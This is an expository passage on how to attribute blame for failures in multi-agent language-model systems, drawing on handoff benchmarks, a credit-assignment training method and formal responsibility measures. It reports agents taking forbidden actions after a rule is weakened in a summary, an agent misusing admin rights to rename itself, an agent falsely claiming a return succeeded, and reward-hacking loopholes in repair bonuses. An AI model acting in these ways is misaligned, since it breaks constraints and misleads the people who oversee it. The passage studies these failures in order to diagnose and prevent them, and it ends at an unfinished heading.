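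Failing to ask is eight times as common as withholding, but this doesn't show that recipients are usually at fault for missing information, because one event can fit both labels. In an example from the paper, a phone agent doesn't tell its supervisor what form of username a login requires, and the supervisor doesn't ask. An annotator will see either a failure to ask or withheld information, depending on which agent they start with.

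Data gaps made up 29.1% of the errors that Lin and colleagues counted, but *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which covers 3,211 failed runs, lists "poor information sharing" among the rarest of its 26 detailed labels. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group labelled. Lin and colleagues looked only at messages between agents, so every error they found was a handoff error. Annotators who label a whole run may record the later mistake that an omission caused rather than the omission itself.

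### When a summary weakens a rule

MAST has no separate label for a weakened constraint. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of loss directly in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. Each of their invented office tasks contains a restriction that an agent must not override, such as a ban on sending a document outside the company while security approval is missing. A reviewer agent with the full record identifies the restriction. Another agent writes the handoff, and an executor then chooses an action based on the handoff and the goal, without seeing the full policy.

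The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had recognised the restriction and the permissions never changed, so any loss of the restriction had to occur after the review. For each task and model, Sun and colleagues compared a handoff that carried the restriction directly with handoffs that transformed it. Some shortened the record or fitted it into an existing plan. Others presented the matter as agreed or low-risk, passed the unresolved approval to the next agent, or cited an earlier exception as a precedent.

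The table gives the main results. Each row rests on 120 or 72 episodes.

| What happened to the restriction in the handoff | Restriction survived | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortened, with the record's structure kept | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Subordinated to a deadline | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Summarised with a change in who is responsible | 65.8% | 30.8% |
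| Framed as a matter of consensus | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Set beside a past exception | 61.7% | 24.2% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described as low-risk | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several steps | 2.8% | 31.9% |

In the paper's opening example, the handoff still mentions the missing security approval, but as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. Searching the handoff for the word "approval" would not reveal the problem.

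The two columns of results don't correspond closely. Shortening over several steps destroyed nearly every restriction, yet it led to the forbidden action only about half as often as leaving the approval for the next agent. One reason is that the measure of survival is strict. For example, a handoff could fail it by losing the safe alternative, even if an executor could still tell that it should stop.

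Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to put pressure on the restriction, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary summaries weaken rules. They told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to treat mere caveats as obstacles. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro lost the restriction in 70.4% of episodes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost it in 22.7% and never chose the forbidden action. Five language models judged 240 of the handoffs without knowing the conditions and largely agreed with the main scoring, but no human panel checked it.

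If the summarising agent receives a correct finding from the reviewer but weakens the rule when passing it on, its message counts as a departure under the rules for a root step, and the error begins there. A request for a shorter text doesn't excuse the agent, because a short text can keep the word "must". But if the developer told it to present everything as compatible with the deadline, it is better to fix that instruction.

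The executor's share of the blame is less clear. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each through two executor setups. With the handoffs unchanged, the executor chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers restored the full description of the restriction, that rate fell to zero, and the executor recognised the restriction in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%. They then left the handoffs as they were and told the executor to check the visible authorisation before acting. It chose the forbidden action 1.6% of the time.

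So the executor could usually have avoided the harm even with the damaged message. But under its original instructions, caveats didn't block action, so it was behaving as its developer intended. An executor that skipped an authorisation check it had been instructed to make would be much more to blame. Checking authorisation also doesn't repair the summary, so another agent that relies on it later could still go wrong.

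When a restriction weakens over several summaries, the root cause is harder to locate. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened the restriction in 25.0% of episodes but never led to a forbidden action. An ordinary handoff with two simulated steps weakened it every time, and the executor chose the forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes. For example, "must have approval" might become "needs approval", then "approval is outstanding", then "approval to follow". It is sensible to place the root cause at the first wording that would allow a careful reader to go ahead, which here is probably the last. If the first change of wording were blamed instead, every paraphrase would count as an error.

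### Was the information missing or ignored?

When a recipient acts as though it lacked a piece of information, an investigator must first check whether the information reached it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that allows this check. In each of its 1,039 tasks, one model starts the work and another takes over at a fixed point. Six models served as recipients and received either the most recent part of the conversation or a structured record of the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. Both versions had the same length in tokens, the units of text a model reads.

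In 300 of the tasks, the recipient had to find the code relevant to a software problem. The structured record helped all six models, and it helped most in the 217 tasks where the first model had seen a relevant file but the recent conversation no longer mentioned it. The system had passed on only the latest messages, and the useful ones were older, so nobody had decided to leave the file out. A recipient can hardly be at fault for not using a file path that was missing from the messages it received.

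The other 739 tasks tested whether the recipient respected what had already happened. With the structured record, the share of tasks in which a model met every requirement rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. This gain depends on the scoring. When Li and colleagues added a requirement about reporting an order's status, five of the six models did worse with the structured record than with the recent conversation, although most of the differences were within the margin of error.

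In some of these tasks, the first model had already updated an order's delivery address. Li and colleagues identified 19 tasks in which both versions of the handoff clearly recorded the address and the completed update, so a missing record could not explain a repeated update. Recipients repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs with the structured record and never with the recent conversation. Both repetitions occurred in the same task, one by DeepSeek V3.2 and one by Qwen 3.5 Plus. Qwen also ended its run without filing a report, the only work left, although it had filed the report when given the recent conversation.

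This clearly shows that a recipient can ignore a plain record, but it also suggests that this is rare for a simple fact such as a completed update. The rate is very uncertain because the test had only 19 tasks and two repetitions. Recipients may ignore other kinds of input more often, and a duty to ask achieves little if the agent then disregards the answer. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the MAST labels to agents that can consult a stronger model. In software repair, ignored input became a substantial source of failure when an outside rule decided when the agent would consult it. On a customer-service benchmark, agents ignored the advice much less often.

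Sending the whole conversation doesn't prevent errors either. With the complete earlier conversation, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of the 739 tasks. That rose to 85.3% when Li and colleagues told it the correct current state directly. The model often had the information in the full conversation but failed to work out what it implied. Suppose the Lyon planner forwards 200 messages, and the €450 limit appears once near the beginning. If the booking agent overspends, the error is its own, because it had the limit and should have found it. But a developer would probably do better to make the planner state the limit than to train the booking agent to search for it.

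## When is the recipient to blame for not catching the error?

In case A, the planner wrote "two nights" when the user had asked for three, and the booking agent saw only the planner's message. Suppose instead that the system attaches the user's request to every handoff. The booking agent reads "three nights" in the request and "two nights" in the planner's message, books two nights for €280, and reports success. The checker is instructed to compare each booking with the user's request, but it approves this one. The hotel allows free cancellation, so the checker could still have had the booking changed.

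The error began with the planner, but two other agents failed to repair it even though they could see it and were able to. Such a failure is called a missed correction. Benchmarks and training methods differ in how they treat missed corrections.

### Three verdicts on one booking

In *LongRCA Bench*, the planner's message remains the root step, and the planner is the natural choice for the responsible role. An explanation may mention the checker's oversight, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues don't score it. Wang, Wu and colleagues also prefer to blame the origin of an error that passes through data.

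In TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs presented in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues blame a later agent for missing an early mistake if that agent was explicitly responsible for checking and correcting it. The mistake was still recoverable until then, so they place the decisive failure at the point where the agent misses it. In their example, one agent makes up a fact at step t, and they blame the verifier, which should detect such errors but lets this one through at step t + 2.

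They also define the failure step formally:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure }

Under the formula, the responsible agent is whichever one acted at t*. The formula doesn't include the agents' duties, so it can give a different answer from the written rule. If the Lyon room had been non-refundable, the booking agent would be to blame under the formula for paying, although nobody had asked it to check anything. Some later agent could nearly always notice a mistake, so under the formula the blame also tends to fall on agents near the end of the run. The written rule limits this by counting only the chances to catch the mistake that some agent had a duty to take.

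Oddly, adding a checker clears the planner of blame, even though the planner's message is the same. This is defensible, because developers add checkers expecting other agents to make mistakes, and a checker that misses a plain mismatch between two and three has failed at its only task. Fixing the checker would also catch similar errors from other agents. But no checker catches everything, and a developer who relied on these labels would see the planner's record improve while it kept writing wrong instructions.

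*Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes Error-Chain-Aware Optimization, a training method that splits the blame for an error equally among the decision that introduced it and any later decisions that ignored it. The paper studies successive decisions by a single agent, but the same rule would give each of the three agents in Lyon a third of the blame.

| Convention | Planner | Booking agent | Checker |
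|---|---|---|---|
| *LongRCA Bench* | All | None | None |
| TraceElephant | None | None | All |
| Error-Chain-Aware Optimization | One third | One third | One third |

A program that named the planner would therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, for the same run.

### How Error-Chain-Aware Optimization assigns blame

The method, which Diao and colleagues shorten to ECHO, trains an agent that uses tools, such as one that handles orders and returns for a shop. (An unrelated method for attributing failures is also called ECHO.) A reward for the final result reflects only whether the whole run succeeded, so the method adds a bonus or penalty for individual actions, based on the verdicts of another language model, the judge.

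For each requirement of the task, the judge gives an action at most one of four labels. It goes through them in this order and uses the first that fits:

- New error: the action makes a distinct mistake that something visible to the agent should have prevented.
- Successful correction: the agent responds legitimately to a visible error, and the results confirm that the repair worked.
- Missed correction: an error already exists, the agent can see evidence of it, and it fails to take a permitted response that was open to it.
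- Inherited consequence: the action carries forward an earlier error that the agent cannot yet see.

If the evidence is too thin or contradictory, the judge gives no label, and the final reward alone applies to that action.

In the paper's example, a user asks for item A and wants to pay only by gift card. The agent selects item B, which is a new error. It then checks whether B is in stock, which is an inherited consequence because nothing has yet revealed the mismatch. When the mismatch becomes visible and the agent carries on with B, it misses a correction. Later it switches back to A, which is a successful correction. Finally, it pays by credit card, which is a new error that violates a different requirement.

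In case A, the two-night booking is an inherited consequence if the booking agent had only the planner's message, and a missed correction if the handoff also included the user's request. It isn't a new error in either version, because the agent is continuing an existing mistake.

### Judging an action without hindsight

The words "three nights" stand out to someone who knows that the user ended up in Lyon without a room for the third night. They may have stood out less to an agent reading a long request with many details. The judge therefore works in two passes.

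In the first pass, it reads the whole run and proposes up to 16 events and the links between them. In the second, it assesses up to eight actions separately. For each one, it sees only the action, the context the agent had at that moment, and the descriptions of the available tools. It doesn't see its earlier proposals or anything that happened afterwards, so a bad ending cannot change the verdict on an action. Six of the eight places go to actions from the first pass, and the other two go to actions chosen by a fixed pseudo-random order, in case the first pass missed something.

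Hindsight still affects which actions are assessed and how much weight each verdict gets. A careless action is more likely to attract scrutiny if a disaster follows than if the run goes well. The two extra places reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Hindsight can help estimate how much an action contributed to a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of how training methods assign credit, describes work that looks backward from the outcome, including a method for language-model agents called HCAPO. But whether the agent should have known better depends only on the information it had at the time.

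Diao and colleagues sort the judge's verdicts into six categories, by label and by whether the evidence is explicit or needs interpretation, and have two people check a sample from each. A category counts in training only if its sample has at least 50 cases and the upper confidence limit on its error rate is no more than 10%. This seems wise, since if the judge regularly mistook inherited consequences for missed corrections, agents would be trained to distrust sound information.

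### Counting the lost night once

Error-Chain-Aware Optimization calculates the size of a loss before dividing it among the agents. If three agents each received the full penalty for the missing night, the system would count one loss three times. Each task requirement has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The size of a consequence c is the weight of the affected requirement times a severity, which is 1 for permanent damage, ½ for reversible damage, and 0 for unconfirmed damage.

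Each responsible decision then takes this share of the consequence:

share = (1 − ζ) / n

Here n is the number of decisions linked to the consequence. The term ζ (zeta) leaves part of the blame unassigned when the origin is uncertain. It is 0 when the record is complete, ½ when there may be other, unidentified sources, and 1 when the evidence about responsibility is missing or contradictory.

Say the Lyon task has requirements for the city, the number of nights and the price, each with a weight of ⅓. The number of nights is still wrong at the end, so the consequence is ⅓. The planner, the booking agent and the checker each receive a third of that, or 1/9. If each received the full ⅓, the total would be 1, and one missing night would count as much as getting the city, the nights and the price all wrong.

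Equal shares of blame don't always lead to equal penalties. The method also adds a fixed penalty for a distinct mistake, regardless of how many others contributed, and it adds weight if the error spread to other requirements.

Diao and colleagues chose equal shares because a single failed run cannot show how much each decision contributed, and they don't claim that the decisions contributed equally. If a failed run contains two errors, the log looks the same whether either one was enough to cause the failure or both were needed.

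### Paying for repairs

If an agent is rewarded for fixing errors, it could put the wrong name on a booking, correct it, and collect the bonus. Error-Chain-Aware Optimization prevents this by rewarding a repair only with a reduction in the penalty for the original mistake. In the experiments, all the repairs of one mistake together could reduce that penalty by at most half. If the penalty for the wrong name is 0.2, correcting it removes at most 0.1, so the agent still scores lower than if it had got the name right the first time.

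This limit doesn't apply to an agent that repairs damage it didn't cause. If the environment's records show that the problem came from an outside fault, such as an error already in the shop's database, the agent can keep the whole bonus. If the problem's origin is unknown, the agent gets no bonus.

An agent can learn to make more mistakes even when each mistake loses it more reward than the repair gains, as Diao and colleagues show with a counterexample. The same model weights control both the mistake and its repair, so a change to those weights might make the repair much more likely and the mistake slightly more likely. Training can favour that change because it increases repairs.

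### From one agent to a team

Diao and colleagues do not cover coordination between agents in their paper. Much of their method should still apply, because its labels describe how a decision relates to an error, regardless of who made the error. The planner's message can be labeled a new error and the booking agent's response a missed correction, just as if one agent had taken both steps.

Judging an agent by what it could see matters even more in a team, because each agent has its own view of the task. This judgment also requires a log of inputs as well as outputs. TraceElephant records the input each agent received at each step. From outputs alone, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the user's request reached the booking agent.

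If the planner and the booking agent are separate models, the planner's mistake is an outside fault for the booking agent, and the rule on repairs can safely give a full bonus for fixing it. But developers often run the same model in both roles. The model would then get a bonus as booking agent for fixing its own mistake as planner, which reopens the loophole. It would be safer to count every error a model makes as its own, whichever role it was in.

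Equal shares are also awkward because the formula counts decisions, not agents. If the booking agent ignores the mismatch in four decisions, it bears four fifths of the consequence and the planner bears one fifth. That may be reasonable if the agent had four chances to catch the error, but the number of decisions could be higher only because the system divides its work into smaller steps. Each extra checker that misses the error also reduces the planner's share.

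### When is a missed correction a fault?

Under the definition Diao and colleagues use, the recipient is to blame only if it could see the discrepancy and had a permitted and feasible way to respond. Chen and colleagues add that checking must be part of the recipient's job. Each of these conditions seems reasonable but is hard to apply in some cases.

**Could the agent see the discrepancy?** It is hard to say whether the checker is to blame for the error in the Fort Lauderdale trip, where it approved a nightly price as a two-night total. Zhang, Feng and colleagues diagnosed the error using the benchmark's pricing rule. If nobody had given the checker that rule, it saw a price with an unexplained unit but no contradiction. A very careful checker would have asked what the price covered, but the case for blame is much weaker than in the Lyon trip, where the checker had two different numbers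 to compare.

Information an agent once had doesn't necessarily count as visible either. In a test of memory, a user asked a small Qwen3 model where they had started their career in 2001. The model had stored the answer in an earlier session and then deleted it, so its search found nothing useful. Diao and colleagues label this search an "inherited consequence" because the model could no longer see the fact or its deletion. The model is to blame for deleting the fact, but not for searching. By the same reasoning, a checker that starts each job in a new conversation shouldn't be blamed for lacking what it knew in earlier ones.

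Evidence against an error is often available. Wang, Wen and colleagues found some in 72% of the 95 failed runs they studied, and no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs, or about 60. These counts include evidence that no agent saw, so they overstate the number of missed corrections. Agents usually had plenty of time to catch the error, since it typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. All these figures depend on a language model's reading of the logs.

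In one run the paper describes, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague. Although evidence of the mistake appeared in two of the results it received, the agent spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

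The Lyon booking agent could see two different numbers of nights, but it could not be certain which was right. The user might have told the planner later that two nights would do, in which case booking three without asking would have been a mistake. Asking the planner was a better remedy, so blame for a missed correction should depend on whether the agent raised the conflict, not on whether it guessed correctly. If the planner had confirmed two nights without rechecking the request, most of the blame would have shifted back to the planner.

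Diao and colleagues accept asking the user as a valid response if the user can settle the matter. They also accept stopping if the agent has permission to stop and doing so prevents the harm. If an agent properly attempts a repair but an unforeseeable outage prevents it, the agent still gets credit for a sound decision, but no bonus for the repair.

An agent's permissions can change during a run. In one example from Diao and colleagues, a customer wanted to return three items, and the shop's system rejected a refund through PayPal. Refunding the customer's credit card would have worked, but the agent needed approval for that, so it was right to ask first. After the customer approved, the agent submitted an empty return for a different order and claimed that the original return had succeeded. Diao and colleagues date the missed correction from the customer's approval, because until then asking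 was the only remedy the agent was permitted.

Some systems give the recipient no way to object. If the booking agent must return a booking and cannot message the planner or decline the job, it may see the conflict but be unable to act on it. The judge then gives the agent no label. The developer who built the system without a way to object seems the right person to blame.

**Was checking part of the agent's job?** In the Lyon case, whether the booking agent shares the blame depends on whether blame requires a duty to check. Chen and colleagues would require an explicit duty, which the booking agent lacks. Diao and colleagues do not require one, perhaps because a single agent has no other agent to rely on.

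It makes sense for an agent's role to determine how hard it must look for errors. If only checkers had to speak up, a booking agent could knowingly make a wrong booking. If every agent had to check everything, they would repeat one another's work, and there would be little point in dividing it. A checker should search the user's request for every detail that the booking ought to match. The booking agent needs the number of nights to do its own job, so it should speak up if it reads two different numbers, much as a builder may have a duty to warn of an obvious defect in the plans. But if the request also mentions a train ticket, and the planner has ordered it for the wrong day, the booking agent has no reason to notice.

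A checker's duty also has limits. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* includes a sample log in which a verifier has to say whether a three-day plan for visiting Disney World is feasible for a family, and it replies that it is. If the plan had contained a wrong ticket price, the verifier could fairly have said that it wasn't asked to check prices. An instruction to "check everything" would remove that excuse, but it would also make the verifier responsible for every error in the run, with no guidance on where to look first.

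In the Lyon case, the checker meets all of these conditions. The booking agent also meets them on the less strict view of its role, provided it could query the planner.

### What would each rule teach the agents?

A developer looking for a bug can use any of these conventions if they know which one produced the label. In training, the choice of convention also affects how the agents behave.

Diao and colleagues trained the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on 92 customer-service tasks from retail and air travel. They compared the results with those of the original models and of other models of the same size trained to use tools. The table gives percentage scores on six tool-use benchmarks. "Best rival" is the highest score among the other trained models.

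| Benchmark | 4B: original | 4B: best rival | 4B: this method | 8B: original | 8B: best rival | 8B: this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3, multi-turn | 25.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| BFCL-v4 | 38.6 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 41.6 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| τ-bench | 33.4 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 36.7 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 15.8 | 33.1 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 40.2 | 40.6 |
| ToolSandbox | 52.9 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 59.7 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
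| ACEBench, agent tasks | 55.3 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.1 |

The method came first on five of the six benchmarks at both sizes, although some of the leads are small. These comparisons are weak evidence about blame, because the other models differed in more than their rules for penalising mistakes.

Comparing ways of rewarding the 8-billion-parameter model is more informative. On τ²-Bench, the model scored 9.5 points higher when trained with the full method than when trained on the final result alone. With a much simpler rule, which penalised only the first error in each run, it scored 2.8 points lower than with the full method. So blaming only the origin of the error, roughly as *LongRCA Bench* does, produced about 70% of the gain.

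The simple rules were less dependable on BFCL-v3, where the full method beat training on the final result by 8.8 points. The best simple rule, penalising every error, finished 4.4 points behind the full method. In the tests where a function was missing, the model did worse with any of the simple rules than with no penalties for individual actions, so misplaced blame can apparently do more harm than assigning no blame.

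Diao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, and each removal lowered the scores on both benchmarks. Scores fell most when the judge no longer assessed actions separately from what the agent could see at the time, which is good evidence that protection from hindsight improves training as well as being fairer. Removing the limit on repair bonuses had the smallest effect, perhaps because the model had little opportunity to discover the loophole in only 75 rounds of training.

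These experiments did not train a planner and a booking agent together, so their results can only suggest what would happen in a team. There isn't much other evidence yet. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 69 papers on assigning credit, and only six of them deal with several agents.

If training penalises only the origin of an error, the planner has good reason to write accurate instructions. But the booking agent isn't penalised for booking two nights when it has read "three", so it can avoid blame by obeying blindly, and the checker has no reason to look closely at anything. Developers could instead use a shared reward for the final result, which would give every agent a reason to catch the missing night. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, this risks free-riding, in which one agent contributes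 almost nothing and still receives an equal reward.

If the checker takes all the blame, the planner can write careless instructions and leave the checker to find the mistakes. The checker may also learn to reject too much, because if it is penalised for every error it misses but not for false alarms, its safest policy is to reject every booking. Developers would need to penalise false alarms as well.

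The survey also warns that if a language model trains against a checker from the same model family, the two can drift together until the checker's verdict carries no information. One remedy is to base the checker on something other than another model's judgment. CriticLean, for example, trains a critic on the results of a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In the Lyon example, an ordinary program could compare the number of nights in the request with the number in the booking.

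Dividing the blame gives every agent some reason to avoid errors, but a bonus for repairs could encourage agents to override instructions needlessly. For example, a booking agent that earns points for correcting the planner may start changing instructions that were right. Error-Chain-Aware Optimization partly guards against this because it rewards only repairs that the results confirm, and departing from a sound instruction would count as a new error. It is less effective against an agent that asks about everything, because it doesn't penalise reasonable questions. Lin and colleagues addressed this in *AgentAsk* by penalising repeated questions.

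Developers could also phase out the bonus for raising objections once recipients have learned to raise them. The survey describes a similar approach by the company behind the Kimi models, which trained an agent to split tasks among many helpers. The agent at first earned extra reward for work done in parallel, but the company gradually reduced this to zero so that the agent could not earn reward by starting useless helpers.

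Other methods in the survey assign credit to smaller parts of a team's work. MALT assigns it by role, C3 by message, and Puppeteer by the decisions of the agent that directs the others. Credit for individual messages seems the most relevant to handoffs, since the planner's mistake was in a single message. It should matter more in long runs, where a reward spread evenly over every step barely shows which steps helped. Most academic experiments have 10 to 100 steps, whereas the Kimi company has reported runs of 4,000 steps with up to 300 helpers.

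To get careful planners and alert recipients, developers could penalize the planner for a wrong instruction even when the error is caught. Error-Chain-Aware Optimization already does something similar with a fixed penalty that remains after a repair. Developers would separately penalize the booking agent and the checker for not reporting a conflict they could see, and the planner could not avoid its own penalty by relying on them.

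## How can blame be divided when both are at fault?

In case E, both agents make a mistake on the same booking. The user again wants three nights in Lyon for at most €450, but the planner writes "two nights", as in case A. The booking agent, which sees only the planner's message and the user's account details, miscopies the guest's name, as in case C. It books two nights in the wrong name, and either mistake alone would have made the booking a failure.

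Neither mistake here passes the test for a decisive error, although both agents plainly erred. If we correct only the planner's message, the hotel has a three-night booking under the wrong name. If we correct only the name, the right guest has a room for two nights, so the run fails either way. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined because it had more causes than it needed. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues annotated the logs of real runs in Who&When, they found that several agents had made mistakes in many of them.

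Blame is sometimes easy to divide if the evaluator scores each error separately instead of marking the whole booking "failed". The planner is then responsible for the wrong number of nights and the booking agent for the wrong name. But some losses can't be separated this way. Suppose the user cancels any booking that doesn't match the request, and the hotel charges a €50 cancellation fee. Either mistake alone would have led to the same fee, so someone still has to decide how to divide it.

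### Why replay blames the planner

An investigator can use replay instead of imagining a correction. Replay means changing one step and running the system again from that point. Suppose the booking agent gets the name wrong in 20% of its runs. If the investigator corrects the planner's message, the agent redoes all its work, and 80% of the replays succeed. If the investigator corrects only the name, every replay fails, because the planner's message comes before the point where the replay starts and still says "two nights".

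The planner's mistake therefore passes the test in most replays, and the agent's never does. This leaves only one candidate for the earliest decisive error, so the planner takes all the blame under the rule that picks that error. This derivation is this reference's own, but it follows from researchers' definitions. Liao and colleagues let the run "unfold accordingly" after a correction, which gives the 80%. Zhang, Yin and colleagues use a stricter wording, in which the later steps are adjusted so that they are correct. That would give 100% and the same verdict.

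The planner gets all the blame only because it acted first. Replay gives a second chance only to the agents that act later. If the booking agent had filled in the guest's details before the planner sent the number of nights, the same two mistakes would have put all the blame on the booking agent. In a handoff the instruction comes first, so replay is always biased against the sender.

This changes little when the recipient is less reliable. If the recipient makes its own mistake in a fraction q of runs, correcting the sender rescues 1 − q of the replays and correcting the recipient rescues none. When q is 70%, the booking agent is much less reliable than the planner, but correcting the planner still rescues 30% of the replays. An investigator who ran only one replay would probably find no decisive error.

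One way to remove the bias is to force the recorded wrong name into the replay after correcting the planner's message. That brings back the first result, in which neither mistake is decisive. Correcting both mistakes together is more useful, because the run then succeeds, which shows that the two mistakes jointly caused the failure. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, reach the same conclusion for a plan that needs two tasks when nobody has performed either. The two omissions together are the cause, since the plan would still fail if only one were changed.

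Automated methods can miss such pairs. Liao and colleagues' method selects up to four suspect steps, and a language model then judges whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. In case E, if the model considered repairing each agent's mistake while leaving the other's in place, it would have to answer no for both agents, but the method would still have to name one of them.

### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

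Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a mistake came to making the difference on its own. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this mistake alone. The degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

and it is 0 if the mistake wasn't a cause of the outcome. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, any of the six could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any single vote mattered, and each voter has responsibility 1/6.

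In case E, the planner's mistake becomes critical once we correct the name, and the wrong name becomes critical once we correct the number of nights. k is 1 for both mistakes, so each agent has responsibility 1/2.

This measure does not depend on what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

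Suppose the booking agent has good reason to think that the planner's messages are right 90% of the time. If the message is right, a wrong name is the only mistake and has responsibility 1. If the message is wrong, the responsibility is 1/2. The agent's degree of blame is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95

This is nearly twice its responsibility. The planner had already spoiled the booking, but the booking agent had no reason to expect that.

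The calculation assumes that the agent should have known the name was wrong. If we instead use the agent's own beliefs, and it was 98% sure that it had copied the name correctly, it gave only a 2% probability to situations in which its action did any harm. Its blame then drops to 0.02 × 0.95, or about 0.02. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice for a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if we go by what the doctor believed, but high if we go by what the doctor should have learned from the literature and a blood-pressure test. The second standard seems right for an agent that had the correct name in the account details, because the first would assign the least blame to the most overconfident agents.

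### The Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, so dividing a €50 fee requires another method, such as the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to share the gains of cooperation, and other researchers later used it to share costs.

To apply it to a failed run, imagine correcting the agents one after another in a random order. At some point a correction turns the failure into a success, and the agent corrected at that point takes the blame for that order. An agent's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which this happens. As a formula, with n agents,

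φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i. The value v(S) is 1 if correcting the agents in S would have made the run succeed, and 0 otherwise.

Two further situations show how the measures differ. In the first, the planner mistakenly writes "two nights". The booking agent and the checker can both read the user's request, and either could have corrected the mistake alone, so all three had to fail for the booking to go wrong. In the second, the booking agent can overrule the planner only if the checker countersigns the change. The planner's mistake stands unless the booking agent and the checker both act, and neither does. The values are this reference's own calculations.

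| Situation | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Case E: either of two mistakes is enough to spoil the booking | Planner 1/2, agent 1/2 | Planner 1/2, agent 1/2 |
| Any one of three agents could have saved the booking | Planner 1, agent 1, checker 1 | Planner 1/3, agent 1/3, checker 1/3 |
| The planner could have saved it alone, the agent and checker only together | Planner 1, agent 1/2, checker 1/2 | Planner 2/3, agent 1/6, checker 1/6 |

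The last row comes from counting the six orders in which the three agents can be corrected. Correcting the planner saves the booking when the planner comes first or second, which happens in four orders. Correcting the booking agent saves it only when the checker comes first and the planner last, which happens in one order.

The degree of responsibility is more useful than the Shapley value for deciding what to fix. A value of 1 means that correcting this agent alone would have been enough, and 1/2 means that one other correction was also needed. If nine agents in turn had failed to notice the planner's mistake, the planner's responsibility would still be 1, but its Shapley value would have fallen to 1/10. The Shapley value is suited to dividing a fee or a fixed penalty, because the shares always add up to the whole.

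Chockler and Halpern saw this limit in their own measure. It assigns responsibility 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, though most people would feel that responsibility is more diffuse in the second. They suggest using the Shapley value to distinguish the two cases. Still, the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did.

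### Could the agents have coordinated?

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give a reason to prefer the Shapley value. They require that the members' shares add up to the group's total blame, that renaming the agents not affect the division, and that an agent get more blame in one scenario than in another if it contributes more to every group's blame in the first. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only division that meets all three requirements.

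They also define the blame of a group, which allows for failures that no single member could have prevented. In their example, 100 people fish in a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do so, and is right. Nobody could have changed the outcome alone, so each has individual blame close to 0, but the group as a whole is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern calculate a group's blame as

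δ × (N − c) / N

Here δ is how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the group had coordinated, c is the extra cost of coordinating, and N sets how heavily cost counts. The group's blame is the highest value the formula gives across all feasible forms of coordination.

An example with a committee of seven shows how this affects each member's blame. A bill needs four votes to pass but fails because five members vote no. The members could have put social pressure on one another at some cost, or changed their own votes at a higher cost. One member who voted no has blame of about 0.073. Another, with the same beliefs but a lower cost of changing her vote, has 0.120. A third voted yes but still has 0.022 because she could have pressed her colleagues to do the same.

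Similarly, in a team of language-model agents, if the planner and the booking agent can easily exchange messages, they could have briefly confirmed the booking before payment, and both bear some blame for not doing so. If the system gives the booking agent no way to reply, they could not have coordinated, and their failure to do so adds nothing to their blame.

The formula depends on beliefs about costs and probabilities. Friedenberg and Halpern allow these to be either the agent's own beliefs or those that society thinks a reasonable agent should have. The second option is probably the practical one for language models, because a developer can't easily determine a model's own beliefs about these things. The definition also assumes that each agent acts only once, which limits its use for runs with dozens of messages.

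### One failed run or many?

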